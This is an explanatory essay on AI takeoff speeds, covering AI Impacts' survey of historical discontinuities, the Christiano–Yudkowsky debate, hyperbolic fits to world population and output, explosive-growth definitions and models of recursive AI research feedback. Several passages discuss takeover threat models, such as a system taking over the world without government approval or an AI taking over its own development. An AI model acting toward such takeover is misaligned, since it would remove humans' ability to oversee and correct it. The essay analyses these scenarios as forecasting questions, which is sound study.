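In mathematics, a quantity is continuous over time if you can make its change as small as you like by taking a short enough interval. Data on AI arrive one model at a time, so they can't show whether progress is continuous in this sense. Suppose five models come out in two years. Their scores fit both a continuous curve made of straight lines between the points and a staircase that stays flat between releases and jumps at each one. More models would narrow the gaps between points but never close them, so both curves would still fit.

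The best score of any released model is a step function of time, because it can change only when a new model is released. By the strict definition, every new record is therefore a discontinuity, however small.

The strict definition also has little to do with surprise. A quantity that jumps by the same amount every January is discontinuous but easy to forecast, and a curve can rise a thousandfold in one afternoon and still be continuous. In their published chat about *Takeoff speeds*, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) did not disagree about continuity in this sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI could arrive abruptly and kill everyone, accepted that some step of the process is always "continuous on some level".

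### A jump measured in years

AI Impacts' measure replaces the mathematical question with one that data can answer. For a trend that rises in a straight line, the calculation is

size of jump = (new value − last value) / past yearly gain − years elapsed

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago, had been gaining 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. At that rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a century with no progress followed by a century's worth at once doesn't count as a jump.

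For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms. Suppose the measure had taken 50 years to rise from 500 to 600, which is 2 units a year on a linear trend or about 0.37% a year on an exponential one. The step from 600 to 800 would then be a jump of 74 years on the exponential trend, instead of 95 on the linear one.

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it represents, and calls it substantial at ten years and large at a hundred. These thresholds are much harder to reach in a fast-moving field. If a quantity grows 2% a year, a ten-year jump puts it only 22% above its trend. If the time horizon METR measures for AI models doubles every 3.6 months, a ten-year jump would put a model's time horizon at about ten billion times the trend value.

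Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had about 2.5 times the estimated time horizon of Opus 4.5, released about ten weeks earlier. This put it about seven months ahead of the trend if the horizon had been doubling every seven months, but only about two months ahead if it had been doubling every 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because METR used different task sets to estimate the two horizons. At the recent pace, a one-year jump would be a tenfold gain, which could matter far more than a 100-year jump in bridge length.

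### Ten large jumps in history

AI Impacts applied the measure to past technologies to see how often jumps occur. It collected about ninety suggestions through questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). It chose cases that seemed likely to contain jumps, and left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished. The results are therefore at best a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

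The survey covers 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and fifteen had one of a century or more. In total there were 88 jumps, 39 of them large. Many came from sparse or noisy records, for which any forecast would have been poor, so a researcher judged which ones clearly broke with an established trend. Fourteen large jumps passed this test, and ten events had produced them:

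| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
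| SS *Great Eastern* | size of ships | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun | altitude | 227 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | highest superconducting temperature | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge | length of bridge spans | over 100 |

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) concludes that large jumps are more common than she had thought, though still not that common. Large, clear jumps made up 1.4% of new data points in a trend but accounted for 14% of all progress on average.

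Two of the trends involve AI, and neither jumped ten years ahead. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point about four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was a few years ahead of trend, though AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

### How the metric and the fitted trend change the answer

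The same invention can be a huge jump on one metric and no jump on another. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, it was far faster than a ship for a short message but slower for one longer than about 1,400 words.

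Small differences in the metric can matter just as much. The Eiffel Tower was a jump of about 10,000 years in the height of the tallest structure ever built, since that record had barely moved since the pyramids. In the height of the tallest structure standing at the time, it was a jump of 54 years.

AI Impacts also chooses the shape of the past trend by judgment, and reconsiders it at each data point. By Grace's figures, explosives went from about half the power of TNT to twice its power in roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. That is a jump of three million years of progress if the earlier trend was a straight line, but only about 5,600 years, using these rounded figures, if it was exponential.

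The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships. But those ships had been growing roughly along a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. It could hardly have been earlier, because a jump on such a curve can't be longer than the time left before the curve reaches infinity. On the other trends, the navy's own record includes eleven tonnage jumps of more than ten years, but on the hyperbola it has no jumps that long.

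A narrow trend can also be smooth while a broader one jumps. Aeroplanes got faster gradually, but they couldn't compete for the transatlantic speed record until 1919, when their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then they were four times as fast as the best liners, so the record jumped. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first plane could have crossed the ocean in 1903, at 30 miles an hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

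Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year from the jump onward. Grace warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump shouldn't assume that the old pace will resume.

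### Continuous, but neither slow nor safe

A takeoff without any jump can still be very fast. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. He is describing a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Similarly, an ability that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year, but if it has been doubling monthly for some time, the jump is zero by AI Impacts' measure.

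*Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), rightly treats speed and continuity as separate questions, but it mixes speed with the shape of the growth curve by describing slow takeoff as linear or exponential and fast takeoff as superexponential or hyperbolic. An ability that doubles every day would count as slow because its growth is exponential, even though it grows a billionfold in a month. Fast takeoff would include an economy whose growth rate rises from 2% to 3% over a century, since that growth is superexponential.

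Christiano's slow takeoff is hyperbolic, because he sees AI as continuing growth that was already accelerating. Suppose world output is inversely proportional to the time left before some date. Output doubles between eight and four years before that date, again between four and two years before, and again between two years and one year before. The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins, so the curve meets Christiano's definition of slow even though it goes to infinity at that date.

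The inference from "continuous" to "safe" is also weak. The best argument for it is that people could test their safety methods on slightly weaker systems and would see trouble coming. But if each generation of AI follows the last within weeks, they would have little time to use what the tests reveal, even if the trend is smooth. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* combines "slow" and "continuous", so it is hard to tell whether the safety comes from more time or fewer surprises.

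Smooth growth can also produce a large gap in power between rivals. Suppose two companies follow the same hyperbolic curve, with one three months behind the other. Each company's capability is proportional to one divided by the time left until its curve reaches infinity. The leader is 1.25 times as capable as its rival a year before its own curve reaches infinity, 4 times as capable a month before, and 14 times as capable a week before. Under exponential growth, the ratio would have stayed constant.

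*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that slow takeoff probably leads to good outcomes more often but isn't unambiguously safer. Raemon, a reader whom Alexander quotes, finds the smooth scenario potentially more frightening because the world would keep changing while people tried to carry out their plans, and because fairly unintelligent systems might cause a catastrophe before superintelligence arrived.

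### When "slow" arrives first

Christiano argues that slow takeoff means AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner". Alexander makes the same point with a graph on which the slow curve stays above the fast one until the end. This is because early AI systems already help with research in a slow takeoff, while in a fast one people do nearly all the research until a breakthrough.

Suppose superintelligence requires ten years of progress at the pace of unaided human researchers. If AI gives no help before the breakthrough, superintelligence arrives after ten years. If AI instead adds 20 percentage points to the pace for each year's worth of progress, superintelligence arrives after about five and a half years. This second, "slow" takeoff therefore reaches superintelligence about four and a half years sooner.

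Yudkowsky objects that this compares the two scenarios on Christiano's terms. People who expect a fast takeoff usually think a breakthrough could come after much less progress. If the breakthrough needs only four years of progress, it arrives in year four with no help from AI, before the slow takeoff has reached superintelligence. Alexander asks in a footnote whether his result is an artefact of where he drew the fast takeoff's cliff. He answers that, wherever the cliff is, researchers with some AI help will reach it sooner than researchers without any. This is correct, but it doesn't show that people who expect slow takeoff should expect superintelligence earlier than people who expect fast takeoff, because the two groups may disagree about where the cliff is.

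### What Christiano and Yudkowsky still dispute

Even with the terms settled, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether weaker AI systems will transform the economy before superintelligence arrives. Christiano argues that someone will build a slightly worse system first, because that is usually easier, and that it would already make the economy grow almost as fast as superintelligence would. Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but denies that they must have nearly as much effect. For example, the first nuclear reactor was still useless an hour before it became critical, even though it was already close.

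A small change in design can have a large effect on a chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 generations. If each leads to 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander doubts that the analogy fits, because AI research has no equivalent of neutron loss. Any system that can keep finding improvements will make progress eventually, so the important question is how long each improvement takes.

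Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans build spacecraft. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, whereas AI companies select for usefulness and would find any easy improvement early. AI Impacts' survey partly supports this. Trends in features that weren't a product's main purpose, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress. The six trends in how well a product did its main job averaged 0.3, and none had a large jump. The sample is small and the trends were chosen for their jumps, so the survey can't settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky answers that, whatever evolution was selecting for, humans prove that a small change in design can open up many abilities at once.

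Yudkowsky also expects regulation to keep the effects of precursor systems out of the economic statistics. Governments can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years, but a system that takes over the world would act without their approval. World output could then stay on trend until a catastrophe. That takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition even if AI abilities had risen smoothly, so output may be a poor warning sign.

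Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether one project can leap far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky cites DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, and its AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano replies that Yudkowsky overestimates how big a jump AlphaGo was. He also thinks such gaps existed because few people had invested in filling them, and expects fewer leaps once companies spend hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars on AI. Spending has since reached that level, so the recent record is a fair test. The jump between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 equalled months of progress, as Christiano would expect, but at the current pace even a one-year lead would be large.

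They also disagree about whether anyone can know the right metric in advance. When Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in predicting text, the blogger Gwern replied that the trend had not shown at what score a model would become useful. Yudkowsky adds that people can always find a smooth line afterwards. The same difficulty arises with sudden benchmark gains. Christiano responds by offering forecasts of gradual change in whatever Yudkowsky considers important, including revenue, jobs and benchmark scores, and asking for a better metric if those won't do.

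For intercontinental missiles, the relevant metric could be known in advance. A ballistic missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, many times the speed of any plane in the 1950s. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted a jump in the speed of transatlantic weapons, because physics fixed the threshold. Nobody has calculated the score at which an AI system could take over its own development or design a superweapon, so a smooth trend in AI gives much less warning.

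Most ordinary evidence doesn't favour either view, because both predict steady growth until shortly before the end. Christiano also gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so he and Yudkowsky disagree in degree. They did find one bet, on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad within a few years, which Yudkowsky thought somewhat more likely than Christiano did. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Alexander had suggested that such a result should move people only a little towards Yudkowsky, which seems right. If one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 10%, seeing it happen only doubles the odds in favour of the first forecaster's view.

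### Is "continuous" a better name than "slow"?

Some writers adopted "continuous" because "slow" wrongly suggests a takeoff that is far off or takes a long time. Barnett defines a continuous takeoff as one that roughly matches what people would have expected by extrapolating from past progress. Critics replied that a mathematical function can be continuous without being gradual, and proposed "gradual" or "incremental" instead, but those words also suggest slowness.

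A deeper objection is that continuity has little to do with whether the future will resemble the past. An S-curve is continuous, but its ceiling is very hard to predict from its early part. Barnett acknowledges a related problem with his own definition. Extrapolating progress from 1700 to 1800 would have badly underestimated the following century, so the Industrial Revolution departed from that trend, but it may have fit a longer trend that already included acceleration. Whether a takeoff counts as continuous therefore depends on which stretch of the past the forecaster extends.

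Other suggested pairs include "smooth" and "sharp", and "soft" and "hard". These are less likely to mislead people about dates, but a smooth takeoff can still take one year or twenty, and people disagree about when takeoff begins and ends. Davidson's three-year forecast gives a starting point, an end point and a duration instead of a label, so someone who expects ten years or six months can disagree with it without first agreeing on what "slow" means.

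## World population and output: hyperbolic fits and explosive growth

Christiano expects AI to continue an acceleration that began long before computers. The evidence for this acceleration comes from estimates of world population and output over thousands of years. Researchers have repeatedly fitted hyperbolas to these estimates, and the most famous of these curves reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

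### The doomsday equation

The physicist Heinz von Foerster published the curve in the journal *Science* in 1960, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Their formula for world population is

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the date in years. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, this corresponds to an r of about 2.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population. Twice as many people means twice the percentage growth.

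Biologists usually assumed that animals in a limited space multiply more slowly as they get crowded, because they compete for food. But von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming limits to its growth. To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and discarded any that seemed to copy others. They then fitted the formula's three parameters by least squares. The typical error was about 7%.

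The date was much less precise than the title, with a margin of error of 5.5 years in either direction. Even the value 2026.87 covers about four days in mid-November. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday and the exact day was a joke.

The paper's subtitle also makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had over the previous two thousand years, a condition that headlines left out. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who wanted to show that such a fixed model was hopeless and that humanity should do something about population growth. Von Foerster's paper ends by arguing that the average family would have to shrink to just over two children.

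### Right about the level, wrong about the growth rate

Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, averages modern population estimates from several sources. The table compares them with the 1960 formula.

| Year | Formula, billions | Estimate, billions | Yearly growth over previous decade, formula | Yearly growth over previous decade, estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
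| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 4.6% | 1.3% |

For thirty years the real population was 5% to 12% above the formula's forecast, so the formula looked good and, if anything, too cautious. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was correct, but the growth rate had peaked at about 2.1% in the late 1960s and was already falling. In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says population fell behind the forecast around 1993. Anyone checking only the population level would therefore have noticed the failure about 25 years after the growth rate stopped rising.

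According to Cohen, the formula failed because von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula gives about 480 billion people for July 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for that month and projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

The older data never determined the doomsday date very precisely. The 1960 paper calculated that Napoleon could have predicted it to within 30 years. But when Taagepera fits a similar curve to modern estimates for the years 400 to 1900, it reaches infinity in 1980, nearly 47 years before the date given by the 1960 formula. Fits published between 1958 and 1979 gave dates from 2005 to 2027. Taagepera thinks these dates were later because the fits included twentieth-century data, in which growth had already begun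 to slow slightly.

Taagepera also modified the hyperbola so that it levels off at 10.2 billion. Before 1900, the modified curve is never more than 0.8% below the original. Fifteen centuries of data therefore fit both curves about equally well, even though the original goes to infinity in 1980.

### More people, more ideas

A hyperbola is easier to take seriously if there is a reason for it. The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use every invention. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the population, P:

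growth rate of technology = gP

For most of history, Kremer assumes, better technology didn't make people richer for long. It produced more food, more children survived, and the population grew until income per person fell back to subsistence. Because land is limited, each additional worker adds less than the one before, which determines how many more people a given improvement can support. If output varies as the two-thirds power of the number of workers, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people, and

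growth rate of population = 3gP

Population growth is hyperbolic in this case, with r equal to 2, because doubling the population doubles the rate of invention, which doubles the population's growth rate.

Kremer compared growth rates with population levels as far back as a million years ago and found that larger populations generally grew faster until well into the twentieth century. He also used the natural experiment created when the ice age ended and rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, regions with more people should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived, and the five regions ranked in that order. The people of Flinders Island had died out. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on exact ancient growth rates, but five regions that also differ in climate, crops and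 animals can't prove much by themselves.

Taagepera describes a more general model in which the growth rate of technology varies as P^m, where P is population. His fit for 400 to 1900 implies that m is about 1.43, so doubling the population would multiply the growth rate of technology by about 2.7. This would make sense if people got ideas from one another as well as on their own, but the exponent depends on the same uncertain data as the date.

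The mechanism also explains why the hyperbola ended. Once better technology made people richer and they chose to have fewer children, new ideas no longer led to more people. Kremer extended his model to include this, with population growth falling at high incomes. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that the slowdown in population growth cancelled an approaching singularity, and that AI might bring it back by turning money into researchers. On this account, whether hyperbolic growth could resume depends on whether AI would replace the missing link between new ideas and more people, and a fit to past population can't establish that.

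### A random hyperbola for world output

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) applied the same idea to world output, the total value of goods and services, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his model, growth depends on the economy's current size and on random shocks. A lucky shock has lasting effects because a larger economy grows faster. The model therefore gives a range of dates when output would become infinite, with a median of 2047.

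Roodman took the result to mean that another great acceleration could happen, most plausibly through AI, and that the world economy may be less stable than standard growth theory suggests. He did not expect infinite output. If growth keeps responding to the size of the economy as it has on average over 12,000 years, output in half of his simulated futures reaches infinity, which is impossible, before 2047. Something would have to change by then, but it could be a slowdown, a collapse or a limit on resources.

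The model fits recent decades badly. Roodman found that growth during the industrial era was faster than the model predicts from earlier history, while growth since about 1970 has been slower. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before output becomes infinite, which in this model happens in 2047. Between 1967 and 2017, the time left fell from 80 years to 30, so the growth rate of world output should have risen 2.7-fold. Instead, it fell from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s.

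Random shocks can explain some of the difference. But Roodman's model has independent shocks in each period, so they can't easily explain fifty years of errors in the same direction. Falling birth rates, which the model leaves out, explain those errors better.

### One hyperbola or a few jumps

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made a more basic objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that estimates of ancient population and output are too unreliable to show steady acceleration. The estimates are about as consistent with long periods of exponential growth at very different rates, separated by a few jumps, such as the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

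The world population estimates that Taagepera collects range from 1 million to 10 million people for 10,000 BCE, and from 5 million to 10 million for 5000 BCE. Over those 5,000 years, the population might have grown tenfold or fallen by half, so even the direction of change is uncertain.

Taagepera's averages also allow a direct test of the hyperbola. If the growth rate is proportional to population, the growth rate divided by population should be the same in every period. The 1960 formula implies a ratio of about 0.55% a year per billion people.

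| Period | Growth per year | Growth rate per billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.01% | 2.6% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.05% | 2.6% |
| 1000–200 BCE | 0.16% | 1.7% |
| 200 BCE–400 CE | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 400–1500 | 0.08% | 0.25% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.16% | 0.31% |
| 1700–1800 | 0.39% | 0.51% |
| 1800–1900 | 0.55% | 0.45% |
| 1900–1960 | 1.03% | 0.46% |

The last column hardly changes from 1700 to 1960, as a hyperbola requires, but it varies about fiftyfold before 1700. The population was much smaller in the last thousand years BCE than between 400 and 1500 CE, yet it grew faster, and it barely grew for six centuries in between. So the case for a hyperbola rests mainly on the 260 years with the best records. Those years also look like one gradual transition from slow to fast growth, which is Garfinkel's alternative.

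Defenders of the hyperbola can reply that one equation with a plausible cause is simpler than a series of jumps that each need their own explanation. They can also reply that Roodman added random shocks to the curve, so a few bad centuries don't refute it. Both replies have some force. But if shocks can account for six centuries of near-standstill, the ancient data are hardly strong support for the curve, because they would also be compatible with many other curves.

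The other reply is that replacing the hyperbola with a series of jumps between exponential growth rates does not show that growth will stay near 3%. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson estimated doubling times of about 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. The growth rate rose about 250-fold in the first jump and 140-fold in the second. World output now grows about 3% a year and doubles in 23 years, so another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between five and nine weeks. Two jumps are far too few to predict the date or size of a third.

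### Two meanings of explosive growth

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, uses about the same threshold. Growth at a constant 30% a year is exponential and doubles output every 2.6 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff could begin below the 30% threshold, at about 19% a year.

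Other economists use "explosive growth" to mean superexponential growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish growth explosions in which the growth rate rises without limit from those in which output reaches infinity at a finite date. Neither definition uses a 30% growth rate as its threshold.

An economy can meet either definition without the other:

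| Economy | Above 30% a year | Superexponential | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 2% | no | no | 1.2× |
| Growth rate climbs from 2% to 4% over a century | no | yes | 1.2× |
| Steady growth of 30% | yes | no | 14× |
| Growth jumps to 40%, then slides to 30% over ten years | yes | no | 20× |

The fastest-growing economy in this table has a falling growth rate. The only superexponential one would seem ordinary to the people living in it, and they would need good statistics to notice that its growth rate was rising.

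A hyperbola that lasts long enough meets both definitions, so they are easy to confuse. On the simplest hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047, growth passes 30% a year in late 2043, a little over three years earlier.

### What steady growth of 2% rules out

Skeptics of explosive growth often point out that output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for about 150 years. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers did not permanently change that rate. The skeptics conclude that forecasters who expect 30% growth are ignoring one of the most stable facts in economics.

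On a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047, the growth rate would have risen almost fivefold between 1920 and 2020. The US growth rate hardly changed over that period, so that hyperbola does not describe growth in the richest countries over the last century. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for a broader set of signs of acceleration, such as faster productivity growth. He found that most were missing and concluded that a singularity was not near.

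A long record of steady growth doesn't rule out a change to a much higher rate. In 1700, output per person had barely grown for centuries in most of the world, and anyone reasoning from that record would have ruled out 2% growth. A steady record does make a change in any given decade less likely. By the rule of thumb that Scott Alexander applied to AI trends, a pattern that has lasted 150 years has about a 12% chance of ending within 20 years and a one-in-three chance of ending within 75. Those figures cover falls in growth as well as rises, so the chance of a large rise must be lower, but a specific reason to expect one could still outweigh the steady record.

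The 2% figure also refers to growth in output per person in countries that already use the best technology, while Davidson's 30% threshold refers to growth in total world output. China's total output grew about 10% a year for three decades as it adopted technology invented elsewhere. That is far below 30%, but it shows that 2% reflects how fast rich countries have found new ideas and is not a limit on how fast factories and equipment can multiply.

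The cause of the steady growth matters more than its length. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that research effort in the United States has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, with no increase in the growth rate. Sceptics can take this as a warning that AI researchers might not speed up growth either. The same estimates imply that 2% growth required research effort to grow by about 4% a year. If that ratio held, which is a big assumption so far outside the data, 30% growth would require research effort to grow by about 60% a year. Copies of an AI system might multiply that fast for long enough to sustain such growth, though human researchers never could.

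Erdil and Besiroglu's case for 30% growth concerns what would happen if machines could replace labour. They argue that if AI can do most of the work people do, the economy can add workers as fast as it can build computers, and output could then grow very quickly even before any feedback within AI research. They consider nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and conclude that such growth is plausible but that high confidence is unwarranted. Because their argument doesn't depend on a fit to history, weak ancient data and a failed forecast from 1960 barely affect it.

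Arguments about limits often rule out infinite growth without ruling out years of very fast growth. No economy can grow to infinity, but ten years of growth at 30% only makes output about 14 times as large. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that tasks which are essential but hard to improve can hold back the whole economy. Suppose production needs every task in fixed proportions, and people now spend a tenth of their working time on tasks that AI can't do. If AI takes over everything else and everyone moves to those tasks, output can rise at most tenfold. This rules out endless acceleration, but a tenfold rise over eight years would still mean average growth of more than 30% a year.

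People who expect fast growth make the reverse mistake when they cite a hyperbolic fit as evidence for annual growth of 30% in the coming decades. The fit supports that forecast only if world output is still on the curve, but output has been falling behind it for about fifty years. They also overstate their case if they argue that AI could replace most labour and call the result a singularity. Replacing labour might raise annual growth to 30% and keep it there, but output would reach infinity only if the growth rate kept rising.

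## The intelligence explosion: superlinear feedback and infinite growth

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. People who make the argument today often add that the feedback from AI to AI research is superlinear. But Good's conclusion follows only if the feedback is strong enough. Even if every machine could design a better successor, progress would slow down if each improvement took longer to find than the last.

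"Superlinear" means rising more than in proportion to a named input, and people who discuss intelligence explosions use it for three different relations:

| What rises, and against what | What "superlinear" then means | Is growth superexponential? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress against time | Twice the time brings more than twice the progress | Not necessarily: t² and t⁵ qualify, and their growth rates fall |
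| Research output against research effort | Twice the researchers make more than twice the discoveries | Not necessarily: discoveries may also be getting harder |
| Speed of improvement against current level | AI that is twice as good improves more than twice as fast | Yes, if the growth rate rises without limit |

A superexponential feedback loop is one in which the speed of improvement rises superlinearly with the current level. Evidence that progress is superlinear in time, or that large research teams are unusually productive, does not by itself show that AI progress will speed up further AI progress.

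### The research-feedback model

Most recent models of this feedback start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to reach the same capability with half the training compute. L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ gives the returns to parallel research effort and is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make 74% more progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth once A has quadrupled.

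With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes the growth rate fall. Jones explained the steady growth of technology by steady growth in the number of researchers. AI could supply that growing workforce itself. If AI systems can do research as well as people, the available labour is the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. Replacing L with CA gives

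dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the equation dA/dt = kA^r with r = 1 + λ − β. The growth rate rises when λ is larger than β.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research. The table shows how much efficiency has grown since then.

| Years after the takeover of research | β = 1 (r = 0.8) | β = 0.8 (r = 1) | β = 0.5 (r = 1.3) |
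|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7× | 3× | 3.8× |
| 2 | 6.2× | 9× | 36× |
| 3 | 13× | 27× | about 3 million× |
| Date of infinity | never | never | 12 days later |

With β at 1, efficiency eventually grows as t⁵. It rises more than 300-fold in ten years, but by the tenth year it is growing only 43% a year. High returns to research effort would not guarantee acceleration either. If λ were 1.2, doubling the effort would produce 2.3 times the progress, but with β at 1.5, r would be 0.7 and growth would slow.

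The model assumes that doubling efficiency is as good as doubling the number of researchers. Readers of *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, objected that copies of one AI system share blind spots. The co-author replied that copying an excellent engineer may beat hiring, because each new hire tends to be less able than the last. This disagreement affects the result. If labour rose only as (CA)^γ, r would be 1 + λγ − β. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, growth would accelerate only if γ were above 0.625.

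### Superexponential but never infinite

In the power-law equation, every r above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. Toby Ord, who also wrote the critique of scaling, shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published on August 28, 2026, that other kinds of superexponential growth never get there. His example is

dA/dt = kA log A

The growth rate is k log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A itself grows exponentially, so it is finite at every date, and so is A. If log A doubles every year, A squares every year, going from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. After ten years, A has more than a thousand digits.

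To separate the two cases, Ord writes the speed of improvement as a general function f(A) and adds up the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A0 to infinity

Growth is singular if this total is finite and f(A) is positive at every level. If f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the total is 1. In the A log A example, squaring A takes a year however large A is, so the total is infinite.

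Ord thinks a growth rate of A log A could describe a population of AI researchers in which each one becomes slightly more productive as the population grows. At that rate, log A grows only exponentially. But he accepts that few functions lie between exponential and singular growth, since A^1.001 and A(log A)² both reach infinity in finite time.

### Generation time

The gap between exponential and singular growth becomes much wider once a model includes generation time, which is how long one pass around the feedback loop takes. In a differential equation, each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, an AI system can help build a better successor, but the successor can't contribute until someone has trained it.

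Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If the feedback is continuous, A reaches infinity after one year. If the improvement instead arrives once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. When each round of improvement takes a fixed time, A can't reach infinity in finite time, however strong the feedback, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

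Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. If Tₙ is the length of the nth pass and ΔAₙ is the improvement it brings, growth is singular exactly when

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … has no limit

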